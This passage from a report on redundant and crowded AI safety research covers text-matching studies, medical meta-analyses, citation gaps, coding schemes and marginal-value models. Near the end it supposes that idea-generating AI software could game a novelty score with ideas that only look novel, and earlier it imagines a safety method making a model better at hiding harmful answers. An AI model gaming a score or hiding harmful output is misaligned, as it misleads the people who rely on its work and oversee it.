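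Later papers seldom cited the earlier papers they matched. The number of matched pairs rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but the number in which the later paper cited the earlier one rose only from 27 to 36. Doron-Arad and Mossel found a citation in 5.3 percent of pairs over the whole period, and a manual check of 176 pairs gave a similar estimate of 6.7 percent.

They repeated the analysis on Europe PMC, another collection of full papers, and on arXiv preprints listed under all three of artificial intelligence, machine learning and language processing.

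| Papers | Matched text, 2015–2020 | Matched text, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fields in CORE | 0.43% | 1.34% | 3.1 times |
| Machine learning, climate change and psychology in Europe PMC | 1.56% | 2.97% | 1.9 times |
| AI preprints on arXiv | about 0.12% | about 0.34% | about 2.8 times |

In a smaller check on the machine-learning papers in CORE, matched text in 2025 was 3.4 times the earlier level, or 2.8 times after filtering out the field's stock phrases. Machine learning has therefore followed the general trend. None of the samples consists of safety papers, though some of the AI preprints are probably about safety.

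Even with a fixed pool, search ranking could have produced the trend. CORE ranks results by how well they fit the search phrase, so as the literature grows, the top results may fit the phrase more closely and resemble one another more. The trend appeared in both the higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves of the 300 papers, but all 300 came from near the top of the list. The arXiv preprints did not come from a ranked search, but their pool grew over time. Neither design rules out both problems, although it would be a coincidence if two different faults had produced such similar increases.

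### Why a shared passage is not a repeated paper

Similar passages can express different ideas, so Doron-Arad and Mossel had a language model summarise each matched passage in at most 20 words, without seeing the other passage in the pair. A second model then compared the summaries and classified 614 of 9,943 pairs as expressing essentially the same idea. There were 139 such pairs in 2025, more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020.

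At most 5.8 percent of the 2,400 papers in the 2025 sample repeated an idea from the papers they were compared with. The share that repeats an idea from anywhere in the literature must be higher, since 3,000 papers are a small part of any of these fields.

An idea in a passage is often not the main idea of the paper. To illustrate a match, Doron-Arad and Mossel wrote two passages on how astronomers infer the gases around a distant planet from starlight that passes through its atmosphere. The two passages count as the same idea, but it is textbook knowledge that anyone who uses the method might explain before reporting a new planet. The program also skipped roughly the first 15 percent and the last 22 percent of every paper, where authors usually state their main claims. The study is therefore poorly suited to finding papers that repeat another's main contribution, and Doron-Arad and Mossel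 don't claim that it does this.

The whole trend could instead be explained by researchers writing with language models. If two researchers ask the same chatbot to polish a paragraph on how sparse autoencoders work, the results may be similar enough to match, even if their drafts were not and their experiments have nothing in common. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider this a plausible contributor but say they can't identify the cause from their data.

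The timing is only partly consistent with ChatGPT and similar tools having caused the rise. The data best fit a rise starting in 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. However, eleven yearly averages can't date a turning point precisely, and the largest increase coincided with the spread of these tools.

The count of repeated ideas still has this problem, because the second model received only passages that had already matched on wording. If chatbots make authors' phrasing more alike, more pairs with the same idea will pass the first filter, even if researchers repeat ideas no more often than before. For a better test, researchers could draw random pairs of papers on the same narrow topic from each year and compare short statements of their main claims, regardless of wording. If the share with the same claim still rose, chatbots' phrasing could not easily explain the increase.

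### When medicine had its answer

Whether a paper is redundant depends on how well established its claims already were. Medical researchers can often calculate this, because many trials ask the same narrow question, such as whether a drug lowers the number of deaths after a heart attack. A meta-analysis pools the results of such trials. A cumulative meta-analysis does so repeatedly, adding one trial at a time in order of date, to show what researchers could have known at each point. After k studies with results y₁ to yₖ, the simplest pooled estimate is

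(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where each weight w is 1 divided by the square of that study's standard error, so more precise studies count for more. The standard error of the pooled estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights. The table applies this to four of the invented teams that trained a chat model on cooking questions, with assumed standard errors.

| Study added | Fall in refusals (points) | Standard error | Pooled fall so far | 95% interval |
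|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 35 | 8 | 35.0 | 19 to 51 |
| Toronto | 32 | 8 | 33.5 | 22 to 45 |
| Seoul | 28 | 4 | 29.8 | 23 to 36 |
| Leeds | 31 | 8 | 30.0 | 24 to 36 |

Toronto's unplanned duplicate and Seoul's replication both narrow the interval noticeably. The Leeds paper hardly changes anything.

Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, collected 50 reports with more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses of medical treatments. One of the earliest concerned streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced deaths after a heart attack. The estimated effect barely changed after researchers enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 trials up to 1988.

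The best-known case is aprotinin, a drug surgeons used to reduce bleeding in heart operations. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) arranged 64 trials of it by date. By the twelfth trial, in June 1992, about 2,500 patients had taken part and the pooled odds ratio for needing a blood transfusion was 0.25. An odds ratio compares the odds with the drug to the odds without it. If 60 percent of untreated patients needed blood, a ratio of 0.25 would mean that 27 percent of treated patients did. Researchers published 52 more trials over the next ten years, bringing the total to more than 8,000 patients. The ratio was then 0.34, which would mean that 34 percent of treated patients needed blood in the same example. The later trials made the drug look somewhat less effective but gave no new reason to doubt that it worked.

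The reports of these trials cited a median of only 20 percent of the earlier trials. The largest trial had 1,784 patients, but 7 of 44 later reports cited it. *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* (Rosén, 2009) says this trial was not properly randomised, which makes the omission less damning. The senior researcher on the trial later agreed that it fell short of current standards.

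Rosén also objects that the first dozen trials probably showed that aprotinin reduced bleeding, but not whether it was safe. A large later trial found that patients given aprotinin were 53 percent more likely to die than patients given rival drugs (95 percent interval, 6 to 122 percent), and the drug left the market. The small trials could not have revealed this: of the 51 in one review that Rosén examined, only seven listed deaths among their objectives, and none had enough patients to detect a difference. Most trials after 1992 were therefore redundant on bleeding and too small to be useful on deaths. A safety technique could be in the same position if thirty papers confirmed that it reduces harmful answers and none properly tested whether it also makes a model better at hiding them.

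When a question counts as settled also depends on how much one trusts the early studies. Ker and Roberts (2015), in *Exploring redundant research into the effect of tranexamic acid on surgical bleeding*, re-examined 126 trials of tranexamic acid, another drug that reduces bleeding. The effect was statistically significant after the second trial, in 1993, if every trial was pooled. But when they kept only the 38 high-quality trials and adjusted for possible errors, the answer was not clear until the 22nd of those, in 2008. They conclude that poor trial quality causes more redundant research than failure to read earlier work does.

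They also looked up why researchers had started each trial. In 60 percent of 118 reports, the reason was doubt about whether earlier results would apply to other patients or operations. Only 4 percent of the trials were meant to confirm an earlier result, and only 4 percent showed signs that the researchers did not know of earlier work. If safety researchers are similar, most papers that look repetitive will include a reason for the work, and coders will have to judge whether the reason is good.

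A simpler test uses official guidelines instead of pooling. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* (Jia, Liang and colleagues, 2023) counted a trial as redundant if it was still recruiting patients a year after national guidelines had made the treatment routine. It examined 983 trials in mainland China that compared four standard treatments for a severe type of heart attack with a placebo or no treatment, and found that 775 (79 percent) were redundant. All 775 reported that the treatment worked, and the next Chinese guideline cited none of them. The paper estimates that 1,091 patients in these trials died because they did not receive the standard treatment.

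The 79 percent figure does measure redundancy, but only for one condition in one country, where an earlier study had already found many redundant trials of one of the four treatments. None of the five eligible American trials was redundant. In *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies*, Lund, Robinson and colleagues (2022) found 34 studies of redundancy in health research. Nearly all reported a problem, and Lund and colleagues warn that studies that found none may have gone unpublished. They also counted at least nine ways of deciding when a question needs no further trials.

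All of these tests benefit from hindsight. Clarke and colleagues cite an analysis of 65 meta-analyses in which estimates typically took four studies to come within 10 percent of their final values. The researchers who did that analysis could not tell in advance which estimates would keep changing.

### Missing citations

The aprotinin trials were not unusual in failing to cite earlier work, which is easier to count than redundancy. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011), Robinson and Goodman studied 1,523 trials included in 227 meta-analyses. The median trial report cited 21 percent of the earlier trials of the same treatment. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 23 percent cited none and another 23 percent cited one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials existed.

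Robinson and Goodman could not tell why authors did not cite some earlier trials, and noted that the authors may have considered those trials when planning their own. Authors can also cite a review that covers the earlier trials instead of citing each one. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* reports that the share of trials citing at least one review rose from 36 percent in 2007–2008 to 72 percent in 2020–2021.

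*More of the same?* found that one paper cited the other in 5.3 percent of matched pairs. Even medical trials of the same treatment usually don't cite one another, so a missing citation is weak evidence that two teams worked independently, and weaker evidence that the later team would have stopped had it known about the earlier work. To find out what safety researchers had read, an analyst would have to ask them.

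### What safety research lacks for such a test

Silva found that 93.8 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so there are plenty of numbers to pool, but metrics with the same name often measure different things. Many papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of working, a team that tries every request ten times will succeed on about 40 percent of them, and a team that tries 100 times will succeed on more than 99 percent. The rate also depends on who or what decides that an answer is harmful.

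*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on safety evaluations, does not calculate a pooled effect when the outcomes are incompatible. It also does not treat a higher attack success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the method of judging answers is unclear.

Other fields combine studies that measure different outcomes by converting each result to a common unit. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people work with AI systems, uses Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. Experiments on quite different tasks can then be combined in a statistical model that allows the true effect to vary between them.

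In experiments on people, the spread is normally the variation between participants. A safety experiment may have only one model, so it isn't obvious which spread to use. Lyon's refusals fell from 95 to 60 percent. Dividing that fall by the variation between individual requests gives a g of about 0.9. If Lyon had repeated the training several times and the refusal rate had varied by 5 points between runs, dividing by that variation would give a g of 7. Both calculations are legitimate, but pooling their results would be meaningless. Safety researchers would first have to agree on which variation to use, and then report enough detail for others to calculate it.

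The models are the hardest part to standardise. Heart surgery patients in 2002 were biologically much the same as those in 1992, but a chat model released this year may differ from last year's in size, training data and safety training, so an old finding may not still hold. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the related point that a study can be strong evidence that a method works on the models tested but weak evidence that it works on others.

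A new model can therefore make an established finding worth checking again. But if an effect has appeared in five successive models from three companies, a paper that finds it in a sixth will usually add little, unless the sixth differs in a way that gives reason to expect a different result. The tranexamic acid trials raise the same difficulty, because almost any surgeon can name an operation in which nobody has tested the drug.

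### How often anyone checks alignment claims

A claim that nobody has checked is not established, so a second paper that reports it may be useful even if that paper presents it as new. The share of redundant papers therefore depends on how much independent checking takes place.

Keivan Navaie's pilot, in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, provides a first indication. The ten papers in it comprised four on training from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With no cases among n papers, the upper end of the 95 percent interval that Navaie uses is

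z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

which gives 27.8 percent for ten papers. If the full study of at least 30 papers also found none, the limit would fall to about 11 percent.

Navaie coded the ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The full study will use two coders. Navaie calls the results indicative but still infers that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The data don't support this inference, because the pilot counted only checks cited in the paper making the claim. Replications normally come after the paper they check, so even a claim that five teams later confirmed would usually score zero. Finding those replications would require searching the later papers that cite each of the ten.

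A separate audit in the same work has a similar weakness. Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on several principles and describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every area, but the published averages are 0.75 for training from human feedback, 0 for red-teaming, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with 83 percent of the individual scores. This suggests that people can apply the criteria fairly consistently, though three papers are a small sample.

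### A coding scheme for safety papers

Without common outcomes, the most practical way to estimate the share of redundant safety papers is to have two coders read a sample and classify each paper's main claims. They would classify claims rather than whole papers because one paper can repeat an old finding and add a new one. The coders would list the claims, search for earlier papers that reported them, and give each claim one of four codes.

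| Code | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| New claim | No earlier paper reported it | Quito finds that ten examples of refusals in the training data prevent the drop |
| Extension to a new model | Earlier papers reported it, but only for other kinds of model | Nairobi tests a model ten times as large |
| Replication | An earlier paper reported it for the same kind of model, and this one sets out to check it | Seoul rebuilds Lyon's experiment |
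| Restatement | An earlier paper reported it for the same kind of model, and this one does not set out to check it | Leeds repeats the finding two years later |

The definition of "earlier" needs a grace period. Jia and colleagues allowed a year, but a shorter period would suit a faster-moving field. With a six-month grace period, the Toronto claim counts as new because the Lyon preprint had been public for only three weeks. Coders should mark such claims as concurrent so that an analyst can count them separately as possible independent duplicates.

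The analyst also needs a rule for what counts as "the same kind of model." A strict rule might require the same model family and a similar size, while a loose one might treat all chat models as the same kind. The loose rule would count many extensions as restatements, so the analyst should publish results under both.

Not every restatement is redundant, so for each one coders would also record whether at least two other independent teams had already confirmed the claim, and whether the new paper adds a useful check, such as a stricter test or a much larger sample. A paper is redundant only if every one of its main claims restates something already confirmed and none adds such a check. The Leeds paper meets this definition, but the Quito paper does not because two of its four claims are new. The value of a replication or an unplanned check is a separate calculation.

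Coders should also record which models each paper tested, how it measured the outcome and how many attempts it allowed. Those records would show which papers are similar enough to pool, which would make a cumulative meta-analysis possible on at least a few questions.

Coders are most likely to err by missing an earlier source, such as a forum post or a language-processing paper, and calling an old claim new. To estimate how often this happens, the analyst could include some papers whose claims are known to be old, without telling the coders which ones. If the coders recognised only 30 of 40 such papers, the true share of restatements would probably be about a third higher than the share they found.

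The sample also has to be fairly large. If 3 of 30 papers were redundant, the 95 percent interval would run from about 3 to 26 percent, which is too wide to show whether redundancy is rare or common. If 20 of 200 were redundant, it would run from about 7 to 15 percent. Comparing two subfields would take about 200 papers from each, and the tracker's three conferences have accepted that many safety papers in only four subfields: interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming.

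## How well the measures predict low marginal value

The crowding claim is about how much the next project would add, but even an exact count of redundant papers would describe work already done. No published study appears to have tested whether any of the five measures predicts how much the next project would add in safety research. A few simple calculations show what a good prediction would have to take into account, and the measures capture only part of it.

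### What another attempt adds

Suppose that several teams try to solve one problem, and each has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, whatever happens to the others. The second team makes a difference only if the first fails, so it raises the chance that somebody succeeds by 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. If p is each team's chance of success, attempt number k adds

p · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

The Poisson model described earlier spreads attempts over many ideas, while this formula covers repeated attempts at one problem and holds only if those attempts are independent. At the other extreme, all the teams share one possible flaw, so they succeed or fail together and attempts after the first add nothing. In an intermediate case, the teams might all rely on an assumption that has a 40 percent chance of being right, and each team might have a 75 percent chance of success if it is right. A single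 attempt still succeeds 30 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3).

| Attempt | Independent attempts | Shared assumption | Succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0 points | 30.0 points | 30.0 points |
| 2nd | 21.0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3rd | 14.7 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4th | 10.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5th | 7.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Chance that somebody succeeds | 83% | 40% | 30% |

The fifth attempt adds about 60 times as much when the attempts are independent as when they share the assumption. From a count of papers, an analyst can learn at best which row of the table a question has reached. To find the right column, the analyst needs to know how the teams could fail, and a paper's wording is a poor guide to that. Two papers on safeguards may share almost no phrases but describe filters trained on the same list of dangerous requests, so that both filters miss the same attacks. Two other papers may have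 nearly identical abstracts but use different models, data and graders.

Marginal value also depends on the importance of the problem, which none of the five measures includes. If a solution is worth 100 units, the fifth independent attempt is worth 7.2 units. With the same chance of success, a first attempt at a neglected problem whose solution is worth 10 units is worth 3.

The value of another attempt also depends on whether the results of earlier ones are known. A fifth independent attempt adds little mainly because there is a 76 percent chance that one of the first four has already succeeded. If all four have reported failure, the fifth again has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. But if the teams share the assumption in the middle column, four failures are strong evidence that the assumption is wrong, and the fifth attempt has only a 0.2 percent chance. A cluster of similar papers reporting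 failure could therefore mark a question that deserves another attempt or one that researchers should drop.

### What a second positive result adds

Many safety papers report an effect that may not be real, and later papers can make it more believable. Suppose that before the invented Lyon paper appears, researchers think there is a 50 percent chance that training on cooking questions weakens refusals. A typical study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (its power) and a 30 percent chance of reporting it if it is not (its false-positive rate). By Bayes' rule, each independent positive result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 80/30, or about 2.7.

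| Positive results so far | Confidence, with a false-positive rate of 0.3 | Confidence, with a false-positive rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 94% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The second paper adds 15 percentage points of confidence when the false-positive rate is higher, compared with 5 or 6 when studies are strict. A second, near-identical paper can therefore be useful in one field and almost pointless in another. Nobody has measured the false-positive rate of safety papers, and independent checks of them appear scarce, so it is not known which column applies to this field.

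The second paper can also matter more in practice than the first. Suppose a developer will change its training only when it is at least 80 percent confident in a result. Its confidence is 73 percent after Lyon's paper, and Toronto's independent duplicate raises it above 80. A third positive result would not change the decision. Toronto's paper would still look like the least original of the papers, because its abstract is almost the same as Lyon's.

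A failed check is informative as well. If Toronto had found no drop in refusals, confidence would have fallen from 73 to 43 percent.

This calculation assumes that the studies can go wrong in different ways. If the Lyon and Toronto studies both used a grader that mistakes polite refusals for answers, Toronto's result would add almost no evidence. The calculation also fails if teams publish only when they find something, because readers would then see mostly positive results whether or not the effect was real.

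### When to spread out and when to work in parallel

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can choose between two methods, and they all agree that the first gives any individual the better chance of finding it. If they all choose the first method for that reason, they will miss a structure that only the second can reveal.

In the simpler version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited workers and k says how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can work. With N workers in total, the community does best when the number on the first method is

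n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Dividing the workforce is worthwhile if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, as when the community is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their prospects are similar.

For example, with 20 workers, prospects of 0.5 and 0.3, and k = 0.1, the formula gives 12.6, so about 13 workers should use the better method and 7 the other. The lower row of the table uses Kitcher's critical-mass curve instead, with the same prospects, and assumes that a method needs all 20 workers to reach its full potential.

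| | All 20 on the better method | 13 on the better, 7 on the other | Added by the 20th worker on the better method | Added by the 1st worker on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early workers add most | 43% | 51% | 0.7 points | 2.9 points |
| A critical mass is needed | 50% | 44% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

Suppose a researcher could be the twentieth person to work on a popular method or the first to work on a worse, neglected one. If early workers add the most, the researcher would add four times as much by choosing the neglected method. If a method needs a critical mass of workers, the researcher would add less by choosing it. The existing publications would be the same in both cases, with many similar papers on the popular method and none on the neglected one, so no count or similarity score could distinguish the two cases.

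Kitcher also asks what happens if the chemists care only about winning a prize. If everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, some will leave the popular method because it is too crowded. In the example's upper row, they would settle with 16 on the popular method and 4 on the other, which gives the community a 50 percent chance of success, close to the best possible. The popular method still has three people too many, in line with Dasgupta and Maskin's view that rivals choose projects that are too similar. In the lower row, no chemist would leave the better method on their own, because one person can't make the other method worthwhile. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. For a funder, that could mean offering several places on a neglected safety question instead of urging individuals to be original.

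All these numbers depend on knowing each method's prospects, which Kitcher admits is an idealisation. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, model scientists who start without that knowledge and search a landscape of research approaches. Safety researchers are closer to this position, since few of them could give a numerical probability that interpretability will ever detect a deceptive model.

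Economists have studied duplication for research as a whole. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, write the output of new ideas as

new ideas = δ · R^λ · A^φ

where R is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas have gone. If λ is below 1, researchers are "stepping on toes", for instance by duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.5, twice the effort yields only 41 percent more ideas, and one more unit of effort adds half as much as the average unit. In this model λ is exactly the ratio of marginal to average output, so it is the number that a measure of crowding should estimate.

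A low λ does not by itself mean that there is too much research. Jones and Williams compared a conservative estimate of society's return on research and development, about 30 percent a year, with a 7 percent return on ordinary investment. They concluded that the best level of spending was at least four times the actual level. The abstract of the published article, Jones and Williams (1998), gives the figure as two to four times or more. The estimated returns are based on the productivity that industries achieved, so they already reflect any losses from duplicated effort.

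The result is a reason to tolerate parallel work when a success would be worth far more than the research costs. But it concerns applied research by profit-seeking firms, and the working paper explicitly excludes basic science. It also addresses how much research to do in total, whereas the dispute in AI safety is mostly about how to divide research among topics. If two safety topics had the same average output per researcher, then under the model, researchers should move to the one with the higher λ, but nobody has estimated λ for any safety topic.

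### Original work that adds little

Papers can be original and still have low marginal value. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that alignment researchers' efforts don't seem to build on one another. In his view, each new researcher with a strong vision tends to pursue a separate path, and colleagues can speed up that work only a little. If so, finding more such researchers would hardly shorten the time to a solution.

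This situation would look healthy on bibliometric measures. The agendas would lie far apart in an embedding map, papers from different agendas would seldom cite the same recent work, and no agenda would duplicate another.

Soares's argument is about time, so it is compatible with the earlier calculation. If 100 independent agendas each had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. But if every agenda needed 20 years of mostly solitary thought, adding more would not produce an answer within 10 years, so whether the additional researchers are useful depends on the deadline.

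A reader from another field replied that several people searching in different places should still find a good region sooner, up to some maximum number of searchers. The reader suggested that in a crowded field even very productive researchers would routinely find that someone had already examined their ideas, and guessed that alignment had not reached that stage. Both this view and the one it answers rest on impressions. But the reader's suggestion would make a good survey question, because researchers know from experience how often this happens to them.

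A novel paper can also add little for the more ordinary reason that nobody needed the answer. If a team trained the Lyon model on knitting patterns in 40 languages to see which language weakened refusals most, the paper would have few close neighbours. A developer who already knew that harmless training can weaken refusals would probably learn nothing useful from it.

### What the measures could be checked against

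Expert opinion is the obvious standard for testing these measures, but it is an imperfect guide to marginal value. Liu and Zhai mention a recent competition, the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, that tests novelty measures against human novelty scores. Reviewers' novelty ratings are hard to separate from their views of a paper's quality, and even a pure novelty rating would not show whether the work was worth doing.

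*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a closer match because it studies safety research itself. It tested whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals based on questions that had motivated proposals by human researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

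At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only among revised judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77 percent of the time. A more conventional comparison, which required another researcher to have scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered only 50 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the labels, but only at its highest reasoning setting; at a low setting it matched 48 percent. The other models were near chance.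 With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The 53 percent figure is more relevant than the 77 percent for checking bibliometric measures, because the higher figure applies to pairs selected because somebody saw a clear difference. An analyst who samples ordinary safety papers can't count on clear differences. If scores follow a bell curve, 53 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between two researchers' scores. A measure could therefore predict true value quite well and still look useless when compared with a single expert's ratings.

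Finished papers may be easier to judge than proposals, because they have results and probably vary more in quality. The researchers in *TASTE* also worked fast. A reader of the paper calculated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work. More careful reading and a better literature search could fix those. Another 23 percent arose from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21 percent arose because researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and these disagreements would remain even if everyone had read all the relevant work.

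Using citations would avoid the need for experts. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research judgment, counts a paper's citations in fixed time windows, fits a straight line and uses the slope as a sign of how far the paper "unblocked" its field. This is easy to compute, but it would penalise original work that is recognised late. It would also be circular as a test of the disruption index or citation concentration, because those measures would use the same citations.

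Use by developers is closer to what many safety researchers hope to achieve. Companies describe their tests and protections in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on safeguards and on evaluations of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. An analyst could trace the methods in such documents to the papers that introduced them.

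Judging research by whether companies adopt it would miss a good deal. A company may use a method without naming its source, and a paper that persuades a company to abandon a bad idea leaves no trace in the finished product. Theoretical work may take many years to affect any model, if it ever does. Companies also have commercial reasons to adopt some methods, so adoption doesn't necessarily mean that a method reduced the risks the researchers had in mind.

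Use also measures a paper's total contribution, whereas the crowding claim is about its marginal contribution. Suppose every developer adopts a precaution because of the Lyon paper. The paper would get full credit, but without it the developers would have read the same finding in Toronto's preprint three weeks later. Its marginal value would be the three weeks' head start plus the extra confidence from having two studies. It would help to ask the developers' staff which papers changed their decisions, and whether they would soon have learned the same thing elsewhere.

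### A study that could test the measures

The most practical test would combine expert ratings with a forecast. An analyst would pick 50 narrow safety questions, including some that researchers often call crowded and some they don't, and calculate all the measures from work published up to the end of 2024. The analyst would then draw four papers from 2025 on each question, including preprints and forum posts, and have experts rate what each one added. If the measures detect crowding, the 2025 papers on flagged questions should receive lower ratings than the others.

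Each of the 200 papers would need about four raters, who would not see the measures, the citation counts or, where possible, the authors' names. They would mainly estimate how much less the field would know or be able to do today if that paper alone had never appeared. They would rate the quality of the work separately, because a careful replication and a careless one can look equally unoriginal. They would also judge what the paper had added given only what was known when it came out, so that a sensible attempt that happened to fail or come second doesn't look like a mistake in hindsight.

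Raters need a list of earlier work, or they will credit papers for findings that are not new. A specialist should compile that list from their own search. If an embedding program chose the closest earlier papers, raters would see the same papers that determine the novelty score, and the score would then seem to predict their opinions.

The procedure in *TASTE* is a good model for the rest. Researchers would score papers alone, record their confidence, discuss disagreements in pairs and revise, and the analyst would keep both sets of scores. At 45 minutes per paper, 800 ratings would take 600 hours, or 30 hours for each of 20 raters, plus discussion time.

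Averaging the four ratings reduces the noise. If r is the correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average of m ratings is

m · r / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

A measure's observed correlation with the ratings equals its true correlation with value times the square root of this reliability. The table shows what an analyst would see if a measure of crowding had a true correlation of −0.5 with the value of later papers.

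| Correlation between two raters | Observed with one rater | Observed with four raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, as in the first round of *TASTE* | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.40 |

With 200 unrelated papers, correlations weaker than about 0.14 can't be distinguished from chance. But four papers on the same question share one crowding score, so for crowding the sample is closer to 50 independent cases than to 200, and the threshold rises to about 0.28. It would therefore be better to study many questions with a few papers each than a few questions in depth. If the raters agreed as little as researchers initially did in *TASTE*, the study might need more questions to detect even a strong relationship.

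A complicated measure, such as an embedding score or disruption index, is worth using only if it predicts low marginal value better than the number of earlier papers on the question, which is easy to calculate once the papers have been sorted. The analyst should choose in advance which version of each measure to test, because testing dozens of variants on 50 questions would produce a few strong correlations by chance. Papers that met the earlier definition of redundancy should get the lowest ratings, and if they don't, either the definition or the raters are wrong.

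Such a study could not include projects that teams abandoned or never published. It would still estimate how often more work adds little to a question that looks crowded by bibliometric measures, an estimate the existing literature lacks.

### Rewarding a novelty score

A measure that passed this test might still fail once researchers had a reason to raise their scores. Suppose a funder supports the top tenth of projects by novelty score, and the score has a 0.3 correlation with value. If both follow a bell curve, the funded projects will be worth about 0.53 standard deviations more than the average project. Applicants then learn to raise their scores in ways unrelated to value. If this doubles the variance of the scores, the correlation falls to 0.21 and the advantage to 0.37 standard deviations, before counting the time applicants spent raising their scores.

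Applicants could easily raise their scores. Depending on the score used, they could rename an old technique, cite an obscure law journal or leave well-known predecessors out of their references. Honest researchers would feel pressure to do the same, because if they described their work plainly and cited its predecessors, they would lose funding to applicants who did not.

Using the novelty score to allocate funding would hurt replications most. Seoul's repeat of the Lyon experiment has almost no novelty by design, so a funder using the score would reject it, even though it might raise confidence in the result from 88 to 95 percent or show that the result is wrong. Penalising duplicates would also give teams another reason to rush, since they could lose credit for coming second.

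Liu and Zhai worry particularly about software that generates research ideas and uses a novelty check to decide which to pursue. Such software could optimise for ideas that only look novel, and Liu and Zhai cite evidence that both people and models already overrate the novelty of ideas written by language models. A program can also test thousands of versions of an abstract against a score in an afternoon, so it would find the score's weaknesses much faster than a human applicant could.

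A funder could limit the harm from misleading scores by using them only to choose which proposals specialists read. It would send each low-scoring proposal to a specialist, along with the earlier papers it resembles, and the specialist would judge whether it was a useful check, an extension or a repeat. The funder should also send specialists a random sample of high-scoring proposals, since those that merely rename an old idea would otherwise be missed.
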